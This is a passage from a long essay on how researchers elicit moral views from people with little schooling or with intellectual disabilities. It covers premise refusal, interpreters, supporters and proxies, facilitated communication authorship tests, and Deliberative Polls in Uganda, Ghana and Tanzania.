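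Their results also show why one round of answers may not be enough. Among people who took part in both rounds of the first study, the share who would not act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%. Most of them heard a different story the second time, so the increase doesn't measure how stable their views were. But Winking and Koster took it as a reason to doubt the measure.

### When people refuse the premise

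In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed Central Asian farmers, many of whom had never been to school. He told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. Then he asked what colour the bears there were. One man replied that he had seen a black bear and never any other kind, and that people where he lived talked only about what they had seen. In *Cognitive Development*, Luria concluded that unschooled farmers reasoned well about practical matters but did not make deductions from unfamiliar statements. Farmers with even a little schooling found such problems much easier.

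The American psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole read such refusals differently after working in Liberia. In one of Scribner's examples, an interviewer told a Kpelle farmer that all Kpelle men grow rice and that Mr Smith does not, and asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man. The farmer said he could answer if he knew Mr Smith, but he had never met him, so he could not. He was clearly reasoning, but from his own premises rather than the interviewer's. On this reading, school teaches people to accept a puzzle's premises and reason only from them. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole found that schooling changed how people handled such problems, while learning to read outside school made little difference.

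The footbridge dilemma requires people to accept much on trust, including that a man's body will stop a trolley and that nothing else will. Someone who refuses to answer may doubt these claims, so the refusal is very weak evidence that she has no view about killing one person to save others.

People who do answer may also reject the premises without saying so. Winking and Koster describe a study of the Yali in Papua, Indonesia, who rarely chose to sacrifice one man for five. The study's researchers thought many feared revenge from the dead man's family. These respondents may have said "no" because they were counting likely deaths that the dilemma left out, though a psychologist would usually interpret that answer as obedience to a rule against killing.

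If someone refuses to answer, the interviewer can ask what else she would need to know. If she asks whether the man has brothers, the interviewer learns something about her view that he would not have learned by forcing her to choose. The interviewer can also ask about a real event she knows of, such as a boat that could not hold everyone. A real event would probably suit Luria's farmers better, but it involves people she likes or dislikes, and other respondents cannot judge the same event.

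People can also have a moral reason for refusing to discuss motives. Barrett and Saxe report that the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea say nobody can know another person's mind, and argue in legal disputes that only God knows why someone did wrong. A Ku Waru respondent who will not say whether a man poisoned a well on purpose may be following a rule about what people are allowed to claim to know.

### Interpreters and machines

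A human interpreter also has to explain the dilemma and answer questions about it. In Nicaragua, the long and strange stories prompted many questions, and Winking and Koster trained their local assistant to answer without hinting at what was right. He said "one would die" and "five would not die", and avoided "killed" and "saved". Few interpreters get such precise instructions. An interpreter who explains the dilemma differently each time may give each respondent a slightly different question. If the interpreter is a neighbour, people may also be reluctant to say something unpopular.

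Machine translation can give everyone the same wording, and a bilingual person can check it before the first interview. It also spares respondents from confiding in someone they know. But when a machine translates a follow-up question during the interview, there is no time for that check. The risk of mistranslation is probably greatest in languages like Chagga, which schools do not teach and which have relatively little text for a system to learn from. Speakers of such languages are also among those most likely to need translation.

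Human and machine translators can both make an answer clearer than it was. Stanley Gruca told his draft board that he "guessed" he would do civilian work. Translating this as "yes" would read better but lose his doubt, and translating it as "he has no opinion" would lose his tentative agreement. Researchers can guard against this by recording the original answer and having a second translator work from the recording without seeing the first translation. They could also compare human and machine translations of the same recordings, and check with the respondent when the versions differ.

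## Answering with a helper

Many people who need help with a question get it from someone they live with or depend on, such as a relative or a care worker, rather than from an interpreter. A supporter helps a respondent understand a question or express an answer, for example by reading the question aloud, explaining a word or writing down the reply, whereas a proxy answers on the respondent's behalf. Supporters often understand a person's way of talking better than any interviewer could, but they also have their own opinions, and some have power over the person they are helping.

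### Who sits beside the respondent

Young people on the client council of a Dutch residential treatment centre saw the results of a satisfaction survey and thought them too good to be true. They suspected that the care workers who had helped with the survey had influenced the answers. Kooijmans, a former coach of the council, and his colleagues tested this suspicion.

Researchers recruited people aged 11 to 23 from three treatment facilities, most of whom had a mild intellectual disability or borderline intellectual functioning. They randomly assigned each person to answer a survey alone, with their care worker, or with a research assistant they had never met. The survey measured satisfaction rather than moral views, with 17 questions about things like how they got on with staff, how much freedom they had and what the group was like. Both kinds of helper had instructions to read every question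 aloud and follow the same procedure, so the two helped groups differed mainly in who the helper was.

| How they answered | People | Average rating (0 to 4) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 49 | 2.49 | 2.53 |
| With their care worker | 40 | 2.88 | 3.00 |
| With a research assistant | 31 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

The care workers' group gave significantly higher ratings than either of the other groups. The format accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.09). Calculated roughly from the averages, the gap was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, much larger than the average effect of adding pictures to a text.

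The other two groups did not differ significantly, but they were too small to show that a stranger has no effect. By the usual margin of error, the research assistants could have moved the average by about 0.3 points in either direction. Five of the 54 people assigned to answer alone asked for assistance, and the researchers left them out of the analysis, so the study provides little evidence about the people who most needed help.

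The experiment can't show which ratings were true either. Kooijmans and colleagues took the results to 17 young people from the same facilities, mostly council members, and asked them to explain the difference. Few were surprised. Many said criticising the care in front of a care worker could cause trouble. A 17-year-old girl said that her care worker and everyone around her had once got angry about a decision she made, and that she now felt insecure about answering such questions with him. But most could not give an example of staff reacting angrily to criticism, and several said staff encouraged them to be honest.

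They also mentioned their dependence on care workers, who arrange visits from family and report on each person's progress, so someone who hopes to go home soon has a reason to seem content. Others said they would look for the answer the care worker wanted, or would avoid criticism because it might hurt her feelings. Kooijmans and colleagues had not seen sympathy described as a source of bias in earlier research.

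These explanations are only suggestions. Many of the young people insisted that they would be honest with anyone, so their explanations were often about other people. Some thought the lower ratings might be the misleading ones, because a person left alone may exaggerate complaints or click anything to finish. Others would have been more open with a care worker they trusted, who knew them and could act on a complaint.

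In this survey, people were judging their helpers' own work, among other things. Answering a general question about promises does not involve judging the helper, so fear and sympathy should matter less, although the wish to give the right answer may matter more. But a moral question can also become personal. Suppose Marta's helper is the brother-in-law who promised to mend her door and forgot. She can hardly tell him that breaking a promise is serious without seeming to complain about the door.

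### Whether a shared answer can be one's own

Some people need a helper to put a thought into words or even to work it out. The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis defend this kind of help in *Liberalism and Individually Scripted Ideas of the Good* (2007) and *Thinking about the Good* (2009). They argue that everyone's idea of the good, meaning their idea of what matters in life, develops in conversation with other people, so needing more help than usual is no reason to think that the idea belongs to someone else. They are responding to liberal philosophers, who hold that a state should respect each person's own idea of the good but have often assumed that she must form it independently.

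They compare the helper, whom they call a trustee, to an artificial leg. The leg does part of the work of walking, but the person is still the one who walks. Similarly, a trustee can do part of someone's reasoning and communicating without replacing her ideas with his own. He has to keep his personality out of it, and he should suggest alternatives when one of her ideas turns out to be unrealistic.

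For example, someone called Marta might be asked why promises matter and say only "she just sat there". A supporter who knows about the hospital asks, "Because she'd stopped looking for anyone else?" and Marta says yes. On Silvers and Francis's account, that reason can be Marta's even though she could not have phrased it. But she may instead have agreed because the suggestion sounded clever.

McCarthy and Howard, in *Supported Decision-Making*, share the aim but think that the prosthesis is the wrong model. Silvers and Francis had drawn on competitive running, where artificial feet may be acceptable but wheels are not, because an athlete on wheels is no longer running. McCarthy and Howard answer that, unlike a runner, a patient making a medical decision gains no unfair advantage from help. Most people talk over important decisions with others, so it would be odd to make disabled people decide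 as if they were alone. A patient may also want a helper for his judgement and his affection for her, which would be lost if he had to suppress his personality. They suggest that a helper could be more like an octopus's arm, which explores with some discretion while the brain keeps overall control.

Their alternative is a rule against domination, under which a helper must not be able to commit the person he helps to a decision that is not grounded in her own outlook. He must justify the decision openly, in terms of what she has shown she cares about. She must have a chance to contest both the decision and his role in it, and the decision does not stand if others can interpret her as contesting it. She can also refuse a helper without giving a reason, and must have regular opportunities to say whether he is still the right person.

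McCarthy and Howard reject the objection that this is only substituted judgement, in which someone decides by imagining what the patient would have chosen. They argue that a substitute need not ask the patient anything, whereas their helper has to find out what she actually thinks and defend his interpretation to others.

This is a persuasive account of medical decisions, where the aim is to reach a good decision together. A researcher who asks for someone's moral view usually wants to know what that person already thinks, and a good discussion may change it. Silvers and Francis's self-effacing helper suits that purpose better. But the Dutch experiment suggests that helpers can't avoid influencing answers just by trying, because the care workers were told to follow a standard procedure and the ratings still differed. If a conversation with a supporter is necessary, the researcher can ask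 for an answer beforehand and record any change afterwards.

Answering with a helper requires the person to be able to reject what the helper says. McCarthy and Howard quote Kristina Chew, who writes about her autistic son, Charlie, and knows she may be very wrong about his experience. He speaks very little and may never be able to correct her. In *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, Wasserman and McMahan accept that assistance increases the autonomy of many or most people with cognitive limitations, but deny that it can do so for people with the most radical limitations, who in their view lack self-consciousness.

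McCarthy and Howard limit their proposal mainly to people whose activity clearly indicates an outlook, but warn against counting only activity that most people recognise as communication. Their warning is a good reason to look harder for signs, but a helper may still misread them. Grove, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Comment on Grace et al. (2024). Expanding Possibilities for Inclusive Research*, raise this problem about a study of young people with profound disabilities. A girl moved towards the researcher, looked at her and leaned in, and the researcher concluded that the girl had chosen to spend time with her. Grove and colleagues find the inference understandable but want the study to include other possible interpretations and describe what happened when someone refused. The girl could not dispute what the researcher wrote. Even if the researcher was right, wanting someone's company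 is very different from holding a moral view.

### Article 12 and the best interpretation

McCarthy and Howard use *Doe v. District of Columbia* (2007) as an example of how not to treat a patient. The case concerned patients with intellectual disabilities who had never had the legal capacity to make medical decisions. The federal appeals court that had heard Stanley Gruca's case held that officials should base decisions on a good-faith view of such a patient's best interests and need not follow her known wishes. According to McCarthy and Howard, the patients who sued had expressed clear wishes about surgery.

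Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) states that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and that governments must give them access to the support they need to exercise it. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and prevent conflicts of interest and undue influence. Article 12 is about decisions with legal effect, such as signing a contract or consenting to treatment. Article 21 protects the freedom to express opinions by whatever means of communication a person chooses.

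In its 2014 General Comment No. 1 on Article 12, the committee that monitors the convention called on governments to replace systems in which someone else decides for a disabled adult according to her best interests with supported decision-making. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". They would infer what she would want from her life and conduct, instead of deciding what is good for her as a guardian traditionally would.

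Governments and professionals disagree about this. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decision-making in some circumstances. Freeman and colleagues (2015) argued in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights* that the committee's position could deprive people in a severe mental health crisis of treatment they need. Supporters of the General Comment answer that doctors and relatives have long used "best interests" to override people whose wishes were clear.

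Critics also say that a best interpretation is still a substitute decision, since somebody else makes it. This is partly true when the person can't confirm the interpretation. But the standard changes what counts as evidence. A guardian who thinks church is boring may leave it out when he judges a woman's best interests, but he can't ignore her forty years of attendance when he interprets her will and preferences.

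The standard is harder to apply when will and preferences conflict. For example, a lifelong vegetarian who avoided meat because she thought killing animals was wrong may, with advanced dementia, reach for a neighbour's sausage. Her behaviour now conflicts with her settled conviction, and she may no longer be able to explain whether she has changed her mind or forgotten that sausages are meat.

Her carers have to decide what to feed her, but a researcher surveying views about animals can leave her answer blank. He can report that she held the conviction for most of her life and that her present view is unknown. An interpretation good enough to guide a decision may therefore be too uncertain to record as someone's opinion.

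Before answering any questions, people may need support in deciding whether to take part in a study. *David Wasserman and Supported Decision-Making in Research* (Cureton, 2026) describes supported decision-making as a way to include people with cognitive disabilities without relying by default on a legal representative.

### What proxies miss

Researchers who can't easily interview someone often ask a relative or carer to answer as a proxy. On mental health, a proxy's answers can differ greatly from the person's own. Kooijmans cites a 2018 study by Scott and Havercamp in which proxies reported problems in 24% of the people with intellectual disabilities they assessed. When people with intellectual disabilities rated their own mental health, almost 68% reported problems.

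The proxies may have missed more than half of the problems, because carers can't observe thoughts and feelings, and people may hide their distress from them. But acquiescence could also have inflated the self-reports if the questions asked whether people had various symptoms. Kooijmans warns that there is often no way to tell whether the self-report or the proxy's report is right. He recommends asking the person first wherever possible and collecting both perspectives, without necessarily giving them equal weight.

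Proxies do better on things they can see. They are good at judging what work someone can do, and better than people with intellectual disabilities at estimating how often something happened over a long period. A carer could probably say how often Marta keeps her appointments, but not whether she keeps them out of duty, habit or fear of a fine. Moral views are therefore among the things proxies report least well.

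*Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* contains an exchange that shows how a proxy could report a person's answer accurately but miss the reason for it. A woman in residential care explained that residents could not go into the kitchen because staff would get into trouble if anyone got burned. When the interviewer asked whether she would like to go in, she said no, loudly and at once. Her reason was "You mustn't get told off by the staff." A member of staff might have truthfully reported that she did not want to go into the kitchen. The interviewer learned that she did not want to be told off, but not whether she would like to cook or thought the rule was fair.

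The same article cites earlier research suggesting that proxies find it hard to set aside their own views, so their answers may reveal more about them than about the person they speak for. A proxy can still provide useful background. If Marta's sister tells the interviewer about the hospital, he can ask Marta about it. The sister's opinion of promises belongs in the results only if she is also a respondent.

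### Facilitated communication

Unlike a proxy report, which names the proxy, facilitated communication can leave it unclear who wrote a message. In this method, a helper called a facilitator holds or steadies the hand or arm of someone who speaks little or not at all, while that person points to letters or types. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, and the American education professor Douglas Biklen made it popular in the United States from about 1990. Families read fluent messages from people who professionals had believed could not read or write. Some messages accused relatives of sexual abuse, which made it urgent to find out who was writing them.

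An authorship check tests whether an answer comes from the respondent or from the helper. The tester gives the respondent information that the helper doesn't have. In one version, the tester shows the respondent a picture that the helper can't see and asks her to type what it was. In another, the respondent and the helper each see a picture that the other can't, and sometimes the pictures are different. If the respondent has seen a key and the helper a cup, "key" is evidence that the respondent wrote the word and "cup" is evidence that the helper did.

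The speech pathologist Howard Shane used this method in 1992 with a teenage girl in Maine whose typed messages had accused her family of abuse. When the girl saw a key and her facilitator, Janyce Boynton, saw a cup, the typed answer was "cup". Boynton stopped using facilitated communication and later described the experience in *Facilitated Communication—What Harm It Can Do* (2012).

*An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues, 1993) reports a larger test with 12 autistic people and nine facilitators at a centre in New York State. The typed answers were correct only when the facilitator had seen the same picture as the autistic person. When the pictures were different, some answers named the one that only the facilitator had seen. Schlosser and colleagues (2014), in *Facilitated Communication and Authorship*, reviewed the controlled research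 and concluded that the messages came from the facilitators.

Most facilitators seem to have been sincere. In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow reported experiments that help explain this. They asked participants to answer questions by sensing slight movements in another person's fingers. The other person had not heard the questions, but participants still tended to answer easy ones correctly and gave that person some of the credit. People can evidently produce an answer themselves and feel that it came at least partly from someone else.

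Defenders of facilitated communication reply that testing makes people anxious and signals distrust, and that naming pictures is especially hard for some autistic people. Those difficulties could explain silence or wrong answers, but not why someone would type the name of a picture only the facilitator had seen.

Defenders also point to more favourable experiments. In *Investigation of Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996) gave 43 students repeated practice over several weeks and reported that some could pass on words their facilitators did not know. Critics thought the controls were too weak to rule out cues. In *Eye-Tracking Reveals Agency in Assisted Autistic Communication*, Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020) studied a related method in which an assistant holds up a letterboard without touching the person. Nine experienced users generally looked at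 each letter before pointing to it, which the psychologists considered hard to explain by cues from the assistant. Critics replied that the assistant could move the board or give other signals, and that the study did not test whether users could convey anything the assistant did not know.

A few people who began with facilitation later typed without anyone touching them. If someone can answer new questions with no helper nearby, that is good evidence that she wrote those answers, but it does not establish who wrote her earlier messages or anyone else's. The findings also don't count against speech devices that people operate themselves with a switch or their eyes.

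Some defenders find the demand for proof insulting, because nobody asks speaking people to prove that their sentences are their own. The insult is real if the words belong to the person being helped. If they are the facilitator's, everyone around her is responding to the facilitator's opinions and may stop looking for the signs she can give. Gruca's draft board doubted him partly because he expressed himself badly. Listeners who similarly give too much weight to articulacy will readily believe a well-written facilitated message.

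### Choosing and checking a helper

The first question is whether a person wants help. Kooijmans notes that many young people in care get help they did not ask for because others assume they can't manage. Yet 49 of the 54 assigned to answer alone did so without asking for help, using an accessible survey that could read the questions aloud. Simplifying the questionnaire, as in the work on everyday skills, also reduces the need for a helper.

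People who want help should choose who gives it, as most of the young people in the focus groups recommended. A helper with no power over the person is safer, but some people trust their care worker most. The researcher can offer a choice of helpers that includes an outsider, and ask in private so that nobody has to reject a care worker face to face. Nobody should have to explain a refusal, as McCarthy and Howard propose for medical decisions.

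An outsider can be someone the respondent already knows. The interviewer in the kitchen conversation had met most respondents several times at day centres and advocacy groups and learned how they communicated. Some of the young people in the Dutch study suggested trained peers, who would understand life in the facility and be on their side. Kooijmans and colleagues liked the idea but thought peers might struggle to help someone who became upset.

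Whether the helper is a relative, a professional or an AI system, researchers should also check that the answers are the person's own. If she depends on the helper to convey her answers, they can start with a factual question. They might show her a short film while the helper is out of the room, then ask what happened in it. If the two of them can't convey even simple facts from the film after some practice, there is little reason to treat their answers to moral questions as hers. If they can, she is able to communicate through the helper, although the helper may still influence the opinions they report.

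Opinions need a different check, because there is no film to compare them with. Suppose the record includes the supporter's suggestion about why Marta's friend "just sat there". The interviewer can ask Marta about another friend, who had already arranged a lift with a neighbour when the promise was broken. If Marta thinks this was less serious, she is using the reason and not just repeating it. Another supporter, who has not seen her first answers, could ask her a few of the questions again on a different day. The interviewer should also record the supporter's words and Marta's separately, so that a reader can see that the longer sentence was the supporter's.

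Letting people choose their helpers makes it harder to compare groups. People who choose a care worker may already be happier with their care, so their higher ratings would not show that the care worker had influenced them. A researcher can record who helped each person and, when someone is content with either of two helpers, pick one at random. Comparing the answers of the two randomly assigned groups would give an estimate of the helpers' influence without forcing an unwanted helper on anyone.

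## Group deliberation with low-literacy samples in Uganda, Ghana and Tanzania

A supporter influences one person's answer, but in a group discussion everyone can influence everyone else, and the organisers usually hope they will. Hearing other people's reasons may help a hesitant speaker put into words a view she already holds, but it may also lead her to adopt someone else's view.

Much of the evidence on people with little schooling comes from Deliberative Polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. An ordinary poll records what people think now, while a Deliberative Poll aims to find out what they would think if they had good information and time to talk. Chirawurah, Fishkin and colleagues (2019), in *Deliberation for Development*, accept that the two may differ. It would be a fault if reading a question aloud changed people's answers, but a change of view is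 acceptable in a Deliberative Poll if it comes from the reasons people heard rather than from the presence of someone more confident.

Most questions in the African polls were about public policy, but some had a clear moral side, such as whether to save money for future generations.

### How a Deliberative Poll works

1. The organisers choose people at random from the population, so that they don't only hear from those who like meetings.
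2. Interviewers ask each person to rate a list of proposals.
3. Those who agree to take part meet, usually for two days, and receive a briefing with arguments for and against the proposals. An advisory committee with varied interests checks it for balance.
4. They discuss the proposals in randomly assigned groups of about 15. A moderator encourages everyone to speak but does not give an opinion.
5. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts with different views.
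6. Interviewers ask for the ratings again, in confidence. The groups do not have to reach a consensus.

Because of the last step, a participant who said nothing for two days counts as much as the most fluent speaker, and can disagree with the whole group without the others knowing.

Participants in richer countries usually read the briefing. For people who could not read, the organisers in Uganda, Ghana and Tanzania made a video, and interviewers asked the survey questions aloud. In Tamale, a city in northern Ghana, the moderators were graduate students who knew the local language. The Tamale video included professors and officials, as well as a toilet attendant, a housewife who grew food in her yard and a car-wash operator who recycled water.

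These changes removed the need to read, but some questions were still difficult. In Tanzania, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, asked people how the country should use its income from natural gas. One question asked respondents to place themselves on a scale. They had to imagine people at point 1 who wanted to save most of the money, people at point 7 who wanted to spend it now even if nothing remained for later, and undecided people at point 4. Respondents had to remember the two positions and the numbers on the scale, and in the second survey they had to do this by telephone.

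### How opinions changed in Uganda and Ghana

*Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues, 2017) describes the first two polls in Uganda, held in Bududa and Butaleja, farming districts with frequent floods and rock slides. About nine-tenths of the people interviewers approached took part, 201 in Bududa and 217 in Butaleja. Two-thirds of the participants had only primary schooling or none. The organisers paid them about seven dollars a day, which probably helped people attend who could not otherwise afford to leave their fields.

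In each district, participants rated the importance of 36 proposals, and 11 of the ratings changed significantly. Some fell, which would not have happened if the discussions had only made people more agreeable. In Butaleja, the share who thought it important to send flood warnings by text message fell from 60% to 42%, while support for sirens rose from 79% to 92%. Fishkin and colleagues think people had realised that they could not rely on electricity or a phone signal. Support for communities clearing silt from riverbeds themselves rose from 52% to 64% in Bududa but fell from 55% to 42% in Butaleja, where people had apparently come to see how much work and machinery it would take.

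The results from Tamale are harder to interpret. In January 2015, 208 people there discussed 40 proposals about water, hygiene and food. Chen (2020) reports in *How deliberative designs empower citizens’ voices* that 28% of them had never been to school and about a third could not read. By the end, the average rating had risen for 39 of the 40 proposals. Participants may have learned how urgent the city's problems were, but two days of friendly attention might also have made them more willing to call everything important, which would be a kind of acquiescence.

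A question is better evidence when each answer has a drawback. One such question was whether farms should grow as many vegetables as possible, even with waste water from toilets, or use only clean water and grow fewer. Nearly everyone already favoured clean water, and the average moved only slightly further in that direction, from 9.0 to 9.5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Participants also learned some facts, with the average share of correct answers on five multiple-choice questions rising from 25% to 38%. For example, the share who knew that malaria was Ghana's deadliest disease rose from 31% to 47%. Chirawurah and colleagues write that scores rose significantly on all five questions, but their table shows that one increase, from 40% to 45%, could be due to chance. Participants gave better-informed opinions at the end than at the start, but they still got most of the questions wrong.

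The published results from Uganda and Ghana compare participants only with their own earlier answers, so the changes may have had causes other than deliberation. In a Nigerian experiment, Castradori, Minozzi and Neblo (2025, *Has Change Begun Already?*) invited randomly chosen constituents to discuss politics with members of the National Assembly. The invited constituents' attitudes became more democratic, but so did the control group's, and the researchers could not establish why. If they had surveyed only participants, they would probably have attributed the whole change to the meetings.

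### What moved opinions in Tanzania

The Tanzanian experiment had a control group and separated the effect of the briefing from the effect of the meeting. Tanzania had recently discovered natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its annual national income. Interviewers surveyed 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban neighbourhoods across the country. About 82% could read and write, a higher share than in the Tamale sample.

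In a random half of these places, the survey team invited seven of every ten respondents to watch a half-hour video about the gas. All 702 watched it. The researchers then randomly invited 401 of them to a two-day meeting in Dar es Salaam, and 370 came. Some weeks later, interviewers telephoned the whole original sample and reached 93%.

Sandefur and colleagues combined related questions into scores. The table gives the effect of each invitation on these scores, in standard deviations, relative to people in places where nobody saw the video.

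| Score | Video only | Video and meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the gas abroad instead of using it for cheap energy | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Saving the money instead of spending it | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Paying money directly to citizens | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Spending on health and education instead of infrastructure | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Transparency and outside oversight | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge of the gas discovery | 0.13 | 0.33 |

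The video taught people some facts but had no detectable effect on their opinions, while the meeting changed several. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.29 means about 61% of the comparison group supported direct payments more than the average person invited to the meeting did. The effect on transparency is less certain because its margin of error just includes zero.

Sandefur and colleagues attribute these changes to deliberation itself, but participants also questioned experts, travelled to the country's largest city and spent two days thinking about one subject. Their knowledge rose more than twice as much as that of people who only watched the video, so they evidently learned from the meeting too. The experiment can't separate the effect of talking to other citizens from that of listening to experts. Adding a group that heard the experts but had no discussions would have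 helped.

On the seven-point question about saving, people invited to the meeting moved from about 4.4 to 5.3, towards spending now. The control group, who had neither seen the video nor attended the meeting, moved almost as much, from 4.6 to 5.4. The meeting therefore probably did not cause the shift, although the paper's abstract says deliberation reinforced the wish to spend quickly.

Individuals' answers changed a lot between the two surveys. People whose support for saving was one standard deviation above the mean in the first survey averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations above it in the second. For direct payments, the figure was 0.19. The meeting can't explain this, because four-fifths of the sample were never invited. Many people probably had no settled view about gas revenue, or had trouble with the scales. The switch from face-to-face interviews to telephone calls may also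 have contributed.

Removing the need to read let people answer, but many of their answers were too unstable to count as firm views, so the answers are a poor record of what any one person thought. The main results can still be sound, because random errors mostly cancel out when researchers compare the averages of large groups.

### Whether the more educated dominated

People with little schooling may defer to a confident graduate, or to whoever runs the discussion. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) reports strong evidence that discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe had a large influence on what groups concluded about oil revenue. Those leaders were free to argue for their own opinions, whereas the moderators in Uganda, Ghana and Tanzania had instructions to keep theirs to themselves. In Tamale, when everyone praised a proposal, a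 moderator asked, "Can we get opposing ideas?"

To test for domination within small groups in Uganda and Ghana, the researchers checked which way each group's average rating moved on each topic. The table gives the share of cases in which it moved towards the starting position of the men, the older participants or the more educated participants.

| | Towards the men | Towards the older | Towards the more educated |
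|---|---|---|---|
| Bududa | 21% | 47% | 24% |
| Butaleja | 25% | 53% | 42% |
| Tamale | 43% | 51% | 54% |

If the more educated had regularly imposed their views, the last column should be well above 50%. It is not, which is some evidence against domination. (On one topic in Tamale, turning waste into energy, 83% of the groups moved towards the more educated, but with 19 topics, one result like that could be chance.)

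The test is crude, though, because it uses the positions that people held before the event. If the educated participants changed their minds after the video and then persuaded everyone else, the test would not detect their influence. The low figures for Ugandan men are also ambiguous. Suppose the men in a group initially rate a proposal 7 and the women rate it 8, and by the end everyone rates it 9. The group has moved away from the men's initial rating, even if a man did all the persuading.

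Men were overrepresented in Uganda, making up 59% of participants in Bududa and 66% in Butaleja. Interviewers picked a person at random from each household, but they had to rely on whoever they met first to list its members, and some women may have been left out. Fishkin and colleagues think the discussions still represented women's interests fairly well, partly because girls' schooling was among the highest priorities at the end. But more than 95% of participants in both districts already called it important before the discussions, so its high final ranking is weak evidence that the men listened to the women.

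Group discussion can also make views more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that groups usually move further in the direction they already lean. In an experiment he helped to run in Colorado, this happened in 80% of cases in one city and 93% in another. In Uganda it happened in 54% and 51% of cases, about what one would expect if the groups had no such tendency. Balanced briefings and confidential surveys may have helped to prevent it.

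Tanzania provides a better test of influence within groups because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so some groups happened to start with more supporters of a policy than others. Participants in those groups did not end up noticeably more favourable to it. The same was true when the researchers looked only at the starting views of male, richer or more educated members.

However, these estimates are imprecise. For direct payments, the margin of error is wide enough that a participant's final score could have risen by more than half a point for every point higher the rest of her group started. Influence is even harder to detect because answers were unstable, so a member's first answer was a poor guide to what she would argue for. The evidence on facilitators is more reassuring, since their own opinions had almost no relationship to participants' later answers and the margin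 of error was small.

Even a perfect comparison between groups would not detect an influence that reached all of them. Before the meeting, richer Tanzanians supported direct payments less than poorer ones did. The meeting reduced support overall, and poorer participants apparently changed the most, so opinion moved towards the view that richer people already held. In a separate survey, 124 officials, academics and other members of the Tanzanian elite also tended to oppose direct payments. The opponents may have had the better arguments, but all the groups heard the same experts, and if the experts leaned one way, every group could have followed them.

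### Moral and technical questions

The choice between sirens and text messages is technical, because everyone wants a flood warning to work. Other proposals depended more on what people owe each other. The Ugandan figures below are the percentages of people who called a proposal important, and the Tanzanian figures are average ratings from 0 to 10 among people invited to the meeting.

| Place | Proposal | Before | After |
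|---|---|---|---|
| Bududa | Encourage girls as well as boys to go to school | 96% | 99% |
| Bududa | Families should consider their resources when planning their size | 76% | 87% |
| Butaleja | Enforce a minimum age of 18 for marriage | 87% | 94% |
| Tanzania | Save some of the money for future generations | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Tanzania | Give money to households with children or elderly people | 7.4 | 6.1 |

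Support for enforcing the marriage age rose by seven percentage points after discussion, from an already high level. Support for girls' schooling stayed stable, but it could hardly have risen any further, so this is weak evidence that discussion changes technical opinions but not moral ones.

The question about future generations is the one most clearly about fairness, and the meeting had no detectable effect on people's answers to it. People rated saving for future generations as fairly important, yet preferred spending now when they had to choose. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because a parent who wants to spend the money on schools and clinics may also be thinking of the next generation. Economists disagree about whether spending on health and education is investment, and the survey question about saving did not account for that disagreement.

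Support for payments to households with children or elderly people fell much more among people who attended the meeting than in the comparison group, where it fell from 7.4 to 7.0. The meeting did not significantly change people's belief that direct payments would fight poverty, but it made them more likely to prefer spending on public services and more doubtful that direct payments would make the government accountable. They may have lost sympathy for these households, or perhaps they still wanted to help the needy and had come to think that a clinic was a better way to do it. In the second case, the question about payments partly measured a practical judgement rather than a moral view, and only a follow-up question about people's reasons could tell the two apart.

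The waste-water proposals in Tamale also combine a factual question, whether dirty water spreads cholera, with a moral one, whether that justifies taking away a farmer's living. One participant addressed both, saying that a ban "will end people's jobs but is right" because people who ate the vegetables would fall ill, and the money saved on clean water would be spent on treating them.

### Argument, testimony and storytelling

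Two American political theorists doubted that a discussion is fair just because everyone is free to speak. Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that deliberation favours calm, orderly speakers, and that listeners give some people little credit however well they argue. She proposed making more room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to turn it into a proposal everyone could accept. Iris Marion Young, in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), wanted to keep argument but add other ways of communicating, including greeting, in which people publicly acknowledge each other, and storytelling, which can explain an experience to those who have not shared it. Their criticism would apply to Stanley Gruca's hearing, where a man with a serious argument failed because he could not present it in the expected way.

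Supporters of deliberation have replied in different ways. In *Toward a Deliberative Model of Democratic Legitimacy* (1996), the philosopher Seyla Benhabib objected that greetings and stories belong to everyday conversation, and that public institutions must justify their decisions with reasons everyone can assess. In *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond* (2000), John Dryzek accepted testimony, greeting and storytelling as long as they do not coerce anyone and the speaker can connect a particular case to a general point. He applied the same conditions to argument.

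Dryzek's answer seems better for people with little schooling, because speakers don't have to start with the general point. If a mother describes how her child fell ill after eating vegetables from a particular field, others can work out that their own children may be at risk.

The transcripts from Tamale suggest that people there did much the same. Chen analysed 3,083 contributions to the small-group discussions, using a computer for most of them and hand-coding all 422 from two randomly chosen groups. Of the 320 opinions in the hand-coded set, 90% came with some justification. A simple reason was enough, such as saying that backyard farming is important because people can sell some of the produce. But in over a third of the justified opinions, participants went further and set conditions or suggested improvements. When the groups discussed lending money to mothers, for example, some participants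 worried that borrowers would run off with it and suggested local savings centres where people deposit their own money.

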